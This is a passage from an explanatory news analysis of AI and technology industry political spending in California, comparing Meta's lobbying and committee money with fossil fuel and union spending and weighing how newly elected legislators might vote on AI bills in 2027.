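The sums partly support the comparison. CalMatters found that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025. Fossil fuel companies, long among the largest spenders in the state, spent nearly the same total, with almost $34 million going to lobbying and $5.3 million to campaigns. The technology industry was therefore behaving like one particularly powerful interest group. Most groups have far less to spend. Bracy's TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy that year, while Meta spent 23 times as much on lobbying alone.

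Meta accounts for roughly three-quarters of the industry's $39 million, so its decisions largely explain why the total was so high. OpenAI reported just over $155,000 in state lobbying and Anthropic just over $200,000. Meta put more than four-fifths of its money into political committees, whereas fossil fuel companies put nearly seven-eighths of theirs into lobbying.

Larsen and other donors add that unions already dominated Sacramento and that business was only restoring a balance. Unions were powerful before 2026, but they had rich opponents. Local News Matters reported after the 2020 election that industries and unions with regular business at the Capitol had spent $34 million independently on that year's legislative races. Oil companies, public sector unions and real estate agents spent the most. California Leads and Grow California spent $41 million in 2026, about as much as all those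 industries and unions spent in 2020, adjusted for inflation.

In CalChamber's own account of 2021, moderate Democrats stopped many of the bills that employers opposed, which also conflicts with the idea that unions control the Legislature. Unions have repeatedly failed to get their AI proposals past Newsom as well.

The industry has a better argument when it says union spending should be judged by the same standard. Unions also choose candidates who share their views, spend heavily to elect them and expect a hearing afterwards. Briceño would have gone to Sacramento directly from leading a union. Critics can answer that unions represent large numbers of California workers who elect their leaders, while Meta's shareholders live all over the world and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. That is a good reason to distinguish the two, but union money can still harm people on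 the other side of a labor dispute.

Both sides can cite the oil industry's campaign spending as a precedent. In 2018 Anthony Rendon, then speaker of the Assembly, told KQED that Democrats had passed measures to curb offshore drilling and expand renewable energy despite campaign support from oil companies. He was less certain about individual members: "Does it influence individual members? I'm not sure." The Legislature can pass major laws that an industry opposes while a few members side with the industry on less visible bills.

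### The new members' first days

The new legislators took office on 7 December 2026, according to KQED's *California's Most Diverse Set of Lawmakers Take Office Today*. CBS News' *California lawmakers begin new legislative session* (2026) listed AI, affordability and insurance among the session's main subjects. The members California Leads helped will therefore have to take positions on AI, even though most of the group's known advertising avoided the subject.

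Their campaigns offer few clues, and Pulido had no prominent AI bill of his own when the session opened. That means little, because many legislators introduce their bills in January or February. Under the state constitution, lawmakers normally can't hear or act on a new bill until 30 days after its introduction, so new members couldn't vote on 2027's AI bills in their first days. McCormick (2026), in *The Clock Starts Monday*, explains that legislative deadlines often determine a bill's fate long before a final vote.

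Committee appointments may be better evidence of influence than a member's first bill. The Assembly speaker appoints members to its committees, and those on the privacy committee vote early on many technology proposals. But an appointment would reflect the speaker's judgment as well as the new member's wishes, so it would not by itself show that a donor had gained anything.

Votes on popular child safety measures won't be a good test of independence either. OpenAI supported the 2026 chatbot law, so a legislator could vote for something similar without upsetting every AI company. Senator Josh Becker's proposal to regulate the pace of AI development would be a harder vote for legislators. If Google and Meta oppose it, the votes and amendment requests of members they helped elect will be much better evidence than anything from the first week.
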